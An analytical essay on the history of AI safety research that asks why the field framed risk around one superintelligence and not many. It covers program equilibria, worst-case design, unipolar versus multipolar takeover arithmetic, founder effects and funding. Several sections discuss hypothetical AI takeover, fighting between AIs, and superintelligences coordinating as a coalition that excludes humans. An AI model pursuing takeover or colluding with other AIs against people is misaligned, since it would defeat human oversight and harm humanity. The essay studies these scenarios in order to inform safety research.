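Mathematical models of many agents are as old as models of one, so the focus on a single agent needs some explanation beyond the mathematics available. Lloyd Shapley published his model of games played over a series of states in 1953, four years before Richard Bellman published his paper on Markov decision processes. AI theorists took expected utility from a book on game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

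Economists also have ways of avoiding the hardest parts of game theory. In a market with thousands of small firms, each can take the price as given, and the economist needs only the price at which supply equals demand. Hanson uses this kind of reasoning to argue that uploads would drive wages down. His model of space colonisation has too many agents to list, yet it is simpler than most MDPs because he asked only which kinds of colonists would survive and did not try to describe individual ones. Someone with his training may well find a competing population easier to analyse than a single mind of unknown design.

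The researchers closest to the single-agent framing also studied games with more than one player. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz had proposed a kind of game in which each player submits a computer program and the programs can read one another. Critch and Krueger describe the resulting idea of a program equilibrium, in which no player wants to replace their program after seeing the other's. In 2014, a group associated with MIRI that included Yudkowsky and Christiano applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

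One of their programs searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays the opponent if it doesn't. When two copies play each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, and a result in logic known as Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate. If its logic is sound, the program never cooperates with an opponent that betrays it, so it meets the condition that Kosoy's argument requires. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano defined idealised agents that can reason about others as powerful as themselves, which AIXI can't do.

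MIRI's researchers could model several agents, but they used games mainly to find out how one ideal agent should make decisions, and much less to forecast how a society of AIs would develop. This focus seems to reflect their interests more than any limit on what they could calculate.

Critch's ratings give another reason to doubt that safety researchers simply used whatever mathematics was available. On his own subjective scale from 0 to 10, he rated the neglect of agent foundations in 2015 at 9, and that of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AIs together by trial and error, at only 5. He estimated that MIRI, with its small staff, produced about half of the world's progress in agent foundations. Its researchers were building many of their own tools, while others were already developing tools for training several AIs together. But Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement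 learning at only 2 out of 10 for its usefulness in preventing an existential catastrophe. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. A safety researcher who knew the multi-agent tools could therefore still have had a reason not to work on them.

Few authors say outright that they kept to one agent because studying several was too hard. Saklakov comes closest, leaving new theorems about several AIs or several groups of people to future work because the equilibria are complex to analyse. But that paper dates from 2026, when the single-agent framing was already decades old. Trivedi and colleagues describe other researchers' habits, and Critch and Krueger qualify their guess with "perhaps". These accounts make it likely that convenient mathematics helped to keep researchers working on single agents once the habit existed, but they are much weaker evidence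 about why Yudkowsky and the others who shaped the field in the 2000s started there.

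## Planning for the worst case

Someone who thinks a takeover by a lone superintelligence is unlikely can still have good reason to spend a career on it, much as an engineer designs a dam for a flood that may not come in her lifetime. The reason depends on how bad the takeover would be and how much an extra year of work could help, and need not depend on how easy the mathematics is.

### Probability, loss and what work can change

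The usual rule multiplies three numbers:

priority = probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the risk that work can remove.

The product is the expected loss that the work prevents. All the numbers in the following table are invented, and a loss of 100 means that humanity permanently loses everything it could have had.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Share removable | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
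| Takeover by a lone AI | 10% | 100 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Harm from many competing AIs, mostly recoverable | 60% | 20 | 1% | 0.12 |
| The same harm, unrecoverable | 60% | 100 | 1% | 0.6 |

In the first two rows, the takeover gets about four times the priority of the multipolar harm even though it is one-sixth as likely. It would keep the higher priority until its probability fell to 2.4%. But the order reverses if nobody can recover from the multipolar harm, and the two priorities are equal at a loss of about 83. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to study if only one of them thinks a world of competing AIs could correct its mistakes.

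The share of each risk that work could remove matters just as much, and there is even less evidence about it. If work could remove a little over 4% of the multipolar risk instead of 1%, that risk would take priority even with a loss of only 20. People may also overestimate this share for problems they already know how to work on.

In a note for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety work done now matters most if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, the danger becomes obvious, society might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before, and researchers know what kind of machine they are dealing with. In a fast takeoff, the world has to rely on safety work done beforehand.

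A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each doubling of total effort removes the same share of the risk, and the world puts in 100 researcher-years before a fast takeoff but 10,000 before the end of a slow one. An extra year of work today adds 1% to the total in the fast case and 0.01% in the slow case, so it does 100 times as much good if takeoff is fast. If the losses are equal, a fast takeoff with a 10% chance then deserves about 11 times as much attention as a slow one with a 90% chance.

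The case for working on fast takeoff leads towards the single-agent framing because Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to be more multipolar. Part of their reasoning was that companies would license copies of their AI. They thought AI safety researchers had already internalised the case for working on fast takeoff, and they approved of this. Their account is useful evidence that hedging against a fast takeoff affected what people worked on, though they gave no figures.

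They did not want strategists to reason the same way, because strategists may affect how fast takeoff is. For example, an AI modelled closely on the brain would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But it might also have trouble improving itself, so building one could make a fast takeoff less likely. A strategist who assumed a fast takeoff would miss this advantage.

The calculation also leaves out how early work influences later work. A few people studying competing AIs now might affect which problems thousands of others take up during a slow takeoff, in which case their extra year would be worth far more than 0.01%.

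Bostrom made a related argument about neglect. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), the large American funder's notes of a meeting with him, he expected research with near-term uses to find money anyway. Problems that arise only with human-level or superintelligent AI were more likely to be neglected, so he thought philanthropists should give them more money even if they were unlikely to exist. This worst-case reasoning, from one of the framing's best-known proponents, favours studying superintelligence over present-day software, but it gives no reason to focus on one superintelligence rather than several.

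People still reason this way. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* applies the same kind of reasoning to when very capable AI will arrive. It weighs the probability of each date against "leverage", which is how much good people's work would do if that date were right.

A whole field still has reason to study more than one risk, because the easiest work on each gets done first. If each doubling of effort removes the same share of a risk, and the table's percentages are the shares that one doubling removes, the best split of effort is proportional to the priorities. For the first two rows, that would mean about 80% of the work on lone takeover and 20% on multipolar harm. In the paper counts, only about 1% to 3% of safety research dealt with several AIs. The comparison is rough, because most of the remaining papers weren't about takeover either, but sensible hedging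 should have produced more multipolar work than that.

### Building for the heaviest load

By June 2001, Yudkowsky was citing caution as a reason for his assumptions. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he pointed out that "conservative" means nearly opposite things to a forecaster and an engineer. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

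He wanted AI designers to think like an engineer building a bridge for tanks, and to assume that takeoff lasts weeks or hours, that the AI has its own advanced nanotechnology, and that it has no need to cooperate with anyone. Designers shouldn't count on an AI depending on the world economy and the existing balance of power, even if a forecaster might reasonably expect it to. An AI that stayed friendly even when it had nanotechnology would probably also be safe running a city's traffic lights, just as a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks.

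Yudkowsky also compared an AI that controls traffic, which has power over a few million lives, with one that has nanotechnology, which could affect billions of people and the whole future. By strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of the second should count as much as certainty of the first. He said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian but thought the calculation made a valid point about which scenarios to prepare for.

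A later version of the argument comes from computer security. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is an imaginary dialogue in which a security professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2400 possible inputs, and perhaps 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. A billion random inputs a second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one. A powerful AI looking for the best way to reach its goal would search similarly, so a designer can't dismiss a failure just because it would almost never happen by accident.

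MIRI recommends removing the assumptions on which safety depends, rather than imagining the strongest possible adversary and blocking each of its attacks, which it calls "ordinary paranoia". For example, a programmer worried about stolen passwords might encrypt the password file and hide the key, but an attacker might find the key. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check but cannot turn back into the original, so the system no longer depends on nobody reading the file.

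MIRI applies worst-case planning to the speed of takeoff. It argues that designers should make an AI suspend itself after a set amount of self-improvement until a programmer has checked the result, so that they don't have to guess how fast it might improve. If this works as intended, it protects people whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond. A designer can therefore prepare for a sudden runaway without believing that one is likely.

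Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* had applied the idea to the most extreme case in 2016. He asked designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, they should treat this as a bug, even if they never expected it to have such power. If NASA learned that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, he argued, its engineers would fix the code, however rarely that happened. He still thought barriers such as a room that blocks radio signals were worth having, but only as a backup in case the design failed.

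This is probably the most direct way that worst-case reasoning leads to the single-agent framing. Rival companies, courts and other AIs that might restrain a machine are barriers outside its design, like the shielded room. A designer who follows the test leaves them out of the main argument for safety. The AI in that argument is therefore alone and unchecked, even if the designer expects the real one to have many competitors.

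### Safe alone, safe together

An AI that passes the test by being safe with unlimited power may still be unsafe in some settings. The test does cover dangers that come from having too much power, since other agents could only reduce what the AI can do. But some dangers come from how systems react to one another, and a system that is harmless alone can still contribute to these.

Suppose one bookseller's program always sets its price 27% above a rival's, and the rival's program always sets its price 0.2% below the first's. Either program would settle on a price at once if its competitor's price were fixed, but together they raise both prices by about 27% every round. In 2011, two programs much like these pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million.

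A defender of the test could fairly answer that those booksellers' programs were stupid, and that an AI which understood its owner would stop long before the price reached a million. That answer is less convincing for two AIs that faithfully serve rival governments, each of which would rather risk a war than let the other get ahead. Imagining an AI as all-powerful reveals little about how it would handle threats, bluffs or an opponent that might strike first, because an AI that can bring about any outcome never faces them.

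Competition can also give an AI's owner a reason to switch off a safety measure. Pausing for approval whenever it gains a new ability makes an AI safer if it is the only one. But if its competitors don't pause, its owner may lose business or a battle while it waits.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, applies security reasoning to the hope that several AIs could keep one another in check. It argues that people who propose this tend to imagine the AIs helplessly betraying one another and don't ask how the AIs might avoid doing so. Programs that can read each other's code can provably cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so superintelligences could probably find a way to coordinate. A cautious planner would therefore treat twenty AIs as a single coalition that excludes people, and so in effect as a single agent.

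But a planner who prepares only for the coalition assumes that AIs are good at cooperating. If they are bad at it, they may fight, and people may die in the fighting. Either the coalition or the fighting could be the worst case, and MIRI's advice to remove assumptions seems to require a plan that works in both.

### One AI or twenty

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue in *The Polarity Problem* that people should hope for many superintelligences rather than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, but if many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Even a minority might protect people, and people might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

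The chance that people stay safe depends heavily on how many of the AIs must be aligned to protect them. If each of n AIs is aligned with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance that all of them are is p^n.

| Number of AIs | At least one aligned, if each has a 10% chance | No rogue at all, if each has a 99% chance of being aligned |
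| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% |

The 88% chance of safety applies only if defence is so much easier than attack that one aligned AI can protect people from nineteen others. In that case, adding more AIs helps even when most are bad. The 37% chance applies if attack is so much easier that one rogue can cause a disaster before ninety-nine aligned AIs can stop it, and adding more AIs then makes people less safe even when nearly all are good.

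Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. With twenty AIs that each have a 10% chance of being aligned, there is about a 32% chance that at least three are aligned, but only about a 4% chance that at least five are. If it takes five to protect people, they would be safer with a single AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned. In a very large population, almost exactly a tenth will be aligned, so people's safety depends almost entirely on whether a tenth is enough.

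The independence assumption also matters a great deal. Companies that use the same training methods may all make the same mistake. If the twenty AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of getting a good one falls from 88% to 10%. Under the same condition, the chance that a hundred reliable AIs include no rogue rises from 37% to 99%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that aligned AIs at war could make humanity a "civilian casualty", and that lasting conflict might be worse than gambling on one AI. They then ask which outcome is more likely. In their simplest model, the first AI defeats the second if

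attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how long the second AI starts after the first, and the other two are how long each side needs to prepare and act. The length of takeoff doesn't appear because both AIs go through it. With days as the unit, an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3 make a single winner almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

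Attacks may well be quicker than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to find the same one the attacker does. If software has 100 equally obvious flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender will have fixed the right flaw only 1% of the time. A defender able to find nearly all the flaws does much better. The model assumes that the AIs don't bargain, and bargaining would make it more likely that several survive.

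So their argument supports studying both outcomes. They prefer many AIs, but provisionally estimate that one winner is fairly likely. Some of their proposals also involve a trade-off. More AI projects would shorten the lag and help preserve a balance of power, but would make it harder for people to detect and disable dangerous systems.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, made the pessimistic assumption that a single catastrophic fast takeoff is enough to end humanity's chances. If every AI project carries some risk of such a takeoff, the chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the danger. At 1% risk per project, the chance of survival would be 37% after a hundred projects, as the table shows. Dewey found four kinds of strategy that might end the danger: international coordination, an AI that acts on its own authority,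 a project that AI has made powerful, or some other decisive technological advantage. Worry about the risk from many projects can therefore lead back to looking for a single winner.

### Choosing among worst cases

Some people seem to have worked on the lone superintelligence as a hedge. One reader of Adamczewski had the impression that many of those preparing for a sudden jump thought it less than 50% likely, but admitted not knowing how many people this described. If that impression is right, it would help explain why researchers might keep an old scenario in mind after deciding it was less likely.

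Worst-case planning doesn't describe the framing's best-known proponents very well. Bostrom told Vice that people should prepare for a rapid transition to superintelligence, but also that he expected one. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an extremely powerful AI after a very rapid takeoff partly because this was the conservative assumption and had the highest stakes, but also because he thought it was the most likely scenario.

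Yudkowsky's choice of a lone AI depended heavily on that belief, because his own list of cautious assumptions didn't support it. He classed a single, monolithic AI as a *non*conservative assumption, and a world of many different AIs with different goals, perhaps forming a society or evolving, as the conservative one. He also considered it nonconservative to assume that a major hostile act would need a majority vote among these AIs. In his view, a careful designer should assume that one hostile AI, possibly among millions, could do humanity severe damage. He thought that developing such a diverse population would make the problem substantially harder, and he warned that designers can choose assumptions so cautious that the problem becomes impossible. He then took a single self-improving AI as his default.

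In one of the field's founding documents, worst-case reasoning therefore favored many AIs, and the forecast of a runaway led the document's author back to a single AI. The size of the loss couldn't have settled the choice between one AI and many either. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the case for putting the reduction of existential risk before everything else depends on nearly all futures being either very good or existential catastrophes. Anyone who accepts that division should count a takeover by one AI as nearly the same loss as a permanent loss of control to thousands. The choice then depends on which is more likely and which people can do more to prevent.

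Some people who focused on terrible outcomes did not take the lone AI as their default. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) considers whether AI will cause suffering on an enormous scale. Its author was at least as worried about the worst case as Yudkowsky but, unlike him, expected a "soft takeoff" in which many parts of society change together, while allowing that a single project might pull far ahead of the rest.

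## Founders, forums and funding

People usually get their picture of the future from books, websites and colleagues rather than working it out themselves. For about twenty years, AI risk had only a handful of these sources, mostly run by people who knew one another. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few birds settle an island and an unusual trait of theirs becomes common there, whether or not it helps them survive. If the single-agent framing is a founder effect, it became standard because the people who started the field happened to hold it, and a different picture would have become standard under other founders.

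This is hard to test because the field started only once. But it implies that the founders controlled the places where newcomers learned about AI risk, and that people with other views had nothing comparable. The framing should also be strongest among newcomers, who have read little else.

### From a mailing list to a bestseller

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, and many were also libertarians. Max More and Tom Morrow started their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and a mailing list followed in 1991. Hanson published *If Uploads Come First* in the magazine, and Bostrom explained his idea of a singleton on the list. Yudkowsky joined the list in his teens, but Hanson was at least as prominent there. Hanson also edited the magazine's 1998 discussion of Vernor Vinge's singularity, according to the CV attached to George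 Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2001 he started a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how much future change a person can contemplate calmly. The institute at first aimed to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Yudkowsky later concluded that building one would be disastrous unless its designers got its goals right.

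That original aim may explain much of the focus on a single AI. Somebody who plans to build one AI will ask how to design it, and has little reason to ask how the AIs of a thousand firms would behave in a market. When Yudkowsky started to worry about the project, he worried about the machine he had been planning to build.

For several years, according to Open Philanthropy, the institute mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. It made technical research its main work only in 2013. Kurzweil and Drexler both spoke at the first summit, in 2006, so the conference didn't promote a single picture.

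Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 with a small part of a gift of over £70 million to Oxford from James Martin, a writer on computing. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the first grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom looked for "brainpower especially" and for people willing to work without an established method. A director who hires this way has a lot of influence over what his staff think about, but Bostrom also took on people who disagreed with him, including Hanson as a research associate.

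The institute also sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, the blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky began in late 2006 and where they debated takeoff. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where any member could post and vote, and the old blog became Hanson's own. LessWrong's organisers advised newcomers to start with Yudkowsky's essays, several hundred posts known as the Sequences.

In its first weeks, LessWrong asked contributors not to discuss AI or the singularity, so that these subjects wouldn't swamp a site about clear thinking. Its readers therefore encountered worries about AI as part of a wider education in probability, expected utility and ideal reasoning. Months of reading about how a perfect mind would make decisions may have prepared them to imagine a superintelligence as a unitary agent.

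Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. The article also says that to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, applicants must win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. Such a rule favours people who already write the way the members do.

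Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a much larger audience. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said in an interview on Overthink's *Episode 101* that it belongs to a small canon that newcomers read, along with books by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Garfinkel came into the field this way.

| Began | Forum or institution | Who ran it at first | What it offered a newcomer |
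| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Extropians list | Max More and colleagues | Many pictures, defended by their inventors |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky and colleagues | How to design one self-improving AI |
| 2001 | SL4 list | Yudkowsky | Discussion among people already interested in superintelligence |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom | Threats to humanity's future, AI among them |
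| 2006 | *Overcoming Bias* | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Both pictures, and an argument between them |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Yudkowsky and his institute | Yudkowsky's essays first, then everybody else's |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | Mostly one winner, with a chapter on many |

The founders controlled most of the places where newcomers learned about AI risk, especially after 2009, but they didn't keep rival pictures out. Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Critch's stories of competing companies both appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they became standard reading.

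Some evidence also suggests that the framing is strongest among newcomers. Most specialists in the 2020 survey said they had become more doubtful of the lone superintelligence since their first year in the field. We would expect this if people arrived through the Sequences or *Superintelligence* and then read more widely. But the arguments were also changing during those years, which could have produced the same answers. Comparing people who came through LessWrong with people who came through ordinary computer science departments would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody seems to have done this.

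### Why Hanson founded no school

Until 2009 Hanson had almost every advantage that Yudkowsky had. He belonged to the same lists, shared the blog and had a link with Oxford, and he had published a much more detailed picture of the future. If the founder effect depended only on arriving early, it should have favoured him at least as much.

Yudkowsky's institute had one subject, and it needed staff, donors and an audience. Hanson had tenure at George Mason University and wrote about AI alongside many other subjects, including health insurance, betting markets, quantum physics and the reasons people disagree. He noted in the proposal that the university later submitted for him that nobody had deliberately funded his work on brain emulations. The work needed little except time, which tenure gave him. Unlike a tenured post, which supports one professor, an institute can hire a dozen people and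 replace them when they leave.

The two men's beliefs probably mattered as well. Yudkowsky told readers that a few capable people had to solve a technical problem before an unknown deadline, which gave those who believed him a reason to leave a job, move to California or send money. Hanson expected competition and ordinary institutions to shape the future, and doubted that a small group could do much about it in advance. The most practical step for a reader who believed his 1994 article was to buy shares.

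People who fear a sudden disaster that a small team could prevent have much more reason to found an organisation than people who expect gradual change through markets. This would help to explain why people settled on the lone superintelligence over its rivals. Moravec thought humanity should retire gracefully, which doesn't require a research institute. Drexler did start one, the Foresight Institute, in 1986, but he too was worried about a dangerous technology.

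If this is right, the framing's success was only partly an accident of who came first. Even if different people had been involved, those who feared a runaway machine would still have been the most likely to set up an institute and recruit for it.

### Two studies of the community

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday* by Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how the field produces and spreads its ideas. Ahmed said on Overthink that they began in 2022 with the people and projects funded by the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed later that year. They then looked at what these people read, where they had trained and where they worked.

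According to the abstract published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the study covers four "sites": online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these support one another and that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might read a forum, ask its career advisers for help, win an essay prize and then publish research that the next student finds on the forum. Members take the ideas with them when they move on to companies, universities and policy organisations.

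According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which warns of an intellectual monoculture, the study also describes close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Ahmed said in the interview that much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and that members build on one another's posts very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. A mistaken assumption could spread fast under those conditions.

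A study that starts from one fund's beneficiaries will tend to find people connected to one another, so it can't show how much closer this community is than others. The study also began when the single-agent framing was already old. Close ties hadn't produced agreement about the future, either. In the 2020 survey, specialists from much the same circles disagreed sharply about which catastrophe was most likely.

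Ahmed said in the interview that people in the community had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics. She didn't mention economics, the discipline that led Hanson to think about wages and competition. This fits the idea that training affects which picture people find natural, though she was listing fields from memory on a podcast and may have left some out.

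The second study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measures who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased hiring software. They then used a language model to remove papers that only seemed relevant, leaving 6,442. They labelled each author by the mixture of safety and ethics terms in their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

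In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The two groups are about equal in size, so random pairing would have given roughly 50%. Chains of co-authors between the groups were also rarer than chance would predict. Chains of five steps linked 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

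Their claim that contact between the sides depends on a tiny elite is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration arises because a few people in any research network write papers with many others.

Safety researchers, then, do work mostly with one another, as a founder effect would require. But insularity would preserve any belief the founders had, including a belief in many competing AIs. Roytburg and Miller also had no reason to separate research on one AI from research on several, so they counted both as safety. A test of the framing would need to label papers by the number of AIs in them and check whether researchers closer to the founders' circle wrote more about single AIs. The data would have to start well before 2020 and include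 forum posts, where much of the early discussion took place.

### Nine red balls and one blue

Funding can make a founder's advantage last. A grant pays for work that helps to win the next grant, so later funding depends partly on who received the first one. Economists call such a process path dependent, and the mathematician George Pólya gave the standard simple model of it.

An urn holds nine red balls and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The red balls could stand for researchers who study one AI and the blue balls for researchers who study many. Each added ball would then be a newcomer who copies a researcher they meet at random.

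The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. The probability that it settles below x is x⁹, so red ends up in the minority with probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, and keeps its majority about 99.8% of the time. Blue's average final share is still the 10% it began with. It has about a 13% chance of ending above 20% and a 24% chance of ending below 3%, which is roughly the top of the range from the paper counts for research on several AIs.

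An early ball changes the outcome far more than a late one. Adding one blue ball at the start raises blue's expected share from 10% to 18%, while adding one when the urn holds 900 red and 100 blue balls raises it only to 10.1%. By this reasoning, $100,000 for research on many AIs in 2006 could have done more to change the field's balance than several million dollars today.

This kind of copying preserves a majority but doesn't enlarge it on average, and it doesn't explain why the urn began with nine red balls. For one colour to take over completely, the larger group has to attract more than its proportional share of newcomers. If the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, blue's chance on the first draw falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82, and after some point every new ball is the same colour.

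The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen in a market. In his model, some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an effect known as increasing returns. The two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. If A happens to get far enough ahead, even the people who would have preferred B choose A, and nobody buys B again. Arthur called this lock-in and attributed it to increasing returns.

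In AI safety, popular subjects have some advantages that help them grow. A student who chooses one can find a supervisor, co-authors and reviewers who know the vocabulary. Personal contacts help too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

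But other forces work against lock-in. The easiest problems in a crowded subject get solved first, and many donors in this community look for subjects that others neglect. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, chooses projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Such criteria favour the less common kind of work, so one would expect work on single AIs to keep its majority and a small minority of other work to survive. The paper counts roughly fit this.

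### Who paid for what

The donation totals for Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, come from MIRI's *Top Contributors* as of April 2026. The dates of Thiel's first gifts come from a less direct source, Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*.

| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiel | Singularity Institute | 2006 | $100,000 in matching funds |
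| Thiel | Singularity Institute | 2007 | $200,000, half of a matching fund |
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | Total | $1.63 million |
| Tallinn | MIRI | Total to 2026 | $1.63 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Hanson | 2016–17 | $277,435 over three years |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 for one year |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2019 | $2.65 million |
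| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2020 | $7.70 million |
| Center on Emerging Risk Research | Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | $15 million commitment |

The 2020 figure is from Open Philanthropy. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, gives a smaller sum, $6.24 million. Tallinn's influence is larger than the table suggests, because he supplies much of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given MIRI another $3.37 million.

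Before 2016 nearly all the money in the table went to a single institute, but its donors didn't necessarily give because of the single-agent picture. Thiel, for example, also funded research on ageing, and in 2008 he gave money to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found many small floating states that would compete for citizens. He seems to have liked ambitious ideas about the future. Some donors may have cared a great deal about a runaway machine, but we can't infer that from the size of their gifts.

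Open Philanthropy is more useful here because it published its reasons. In 2016 it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written work, and the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Open Philanthropy concluded that a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce comparable work in one to three years. Its advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within twenty years.

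It therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year but still gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called the largest grant it had received to date. The donor's reasons for giving included doubt about its own verdict, a wish for more varied approaches, and recognition that MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else had. By the donor's own account, then, part of the money rewarded MIRI for starting early, which is a form of path dependence, though the donor was also funding an approach it considered unusual.

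The grant grew to $3.75 million the following year. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher it trusted had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made other grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. It remained sceptical of the research overall but aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

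### Money for a world of many actors

In June 2016, a few months before MIRI announced its grant, Open Philanthropy agreed to pay the best-known critic of the lone superintelligence to study a multipolar future. This grant is evidence that funders did not create the framing by paying only for work that fitted it.

Hanson had written the proposal in May 2015 for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that was running the first large grant competition in AI safety. It attracted nearly 300 applicants and funded 37 projects, including one of MIRI's, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Hanson evidently didn't win a grant, since he was looking for money for the same work a year later. The institute turned down more than four-fifths of applicants and kept their proposals private, so his rejection is weak evidence of its attitude to multipolar research.

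His plan rested on the assumptions that human-level AI would come from a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, with costs and benefits like those of existing software, and that no one actor would dominate the making or use of these tools. He planned to spend one year collecting what economists and engineers knew about the cost of software, a second applying it to AI near human level, and a third writing up the results, possibly including a book.

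George Mason University's budget came to $264,525. It covered a quarter of Hanson's time during term, half his time in the summer, and a research assistant at about $30,000 a year. In July 2017, a supplement of $12,910 for the rising cost of releasing Hanson from teaching brought the total to $277,435.

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding Hanson's study in *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*. It found his book *The Age of Em* thoughtful, though it didn't accept all of its claims, and thought Hanson original and well informed about both economics and AI. He already had a plan, would probably work on something else without the money, and seemed unlikely to get it from another funder. Open Philanthropy also wanted more careful studies of AI scenarios in general and hoped this one would serve as a model.

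It didn't think Hanson's scenario was necessarily the most likely one. Its main worry was that, in hindsight, the scenario might look very unlikely in a way that could have been foreseen, for instance because advanced AI turned out to be quite different from other software. It accepted that risk because it saw value in having many scenarios analysed.

The worry was well founded. Developers now build the leading AI systems by training large models on enormous amounts of data, not by gradually accumulating separate hand-written tools. But this counts only against Hanson's first assumption. The second has held up much better so far, since several companies with similar systems are still competing. By combining the two assumptions, the project made its multipolar half depend on a guess about how engineers would build AI.

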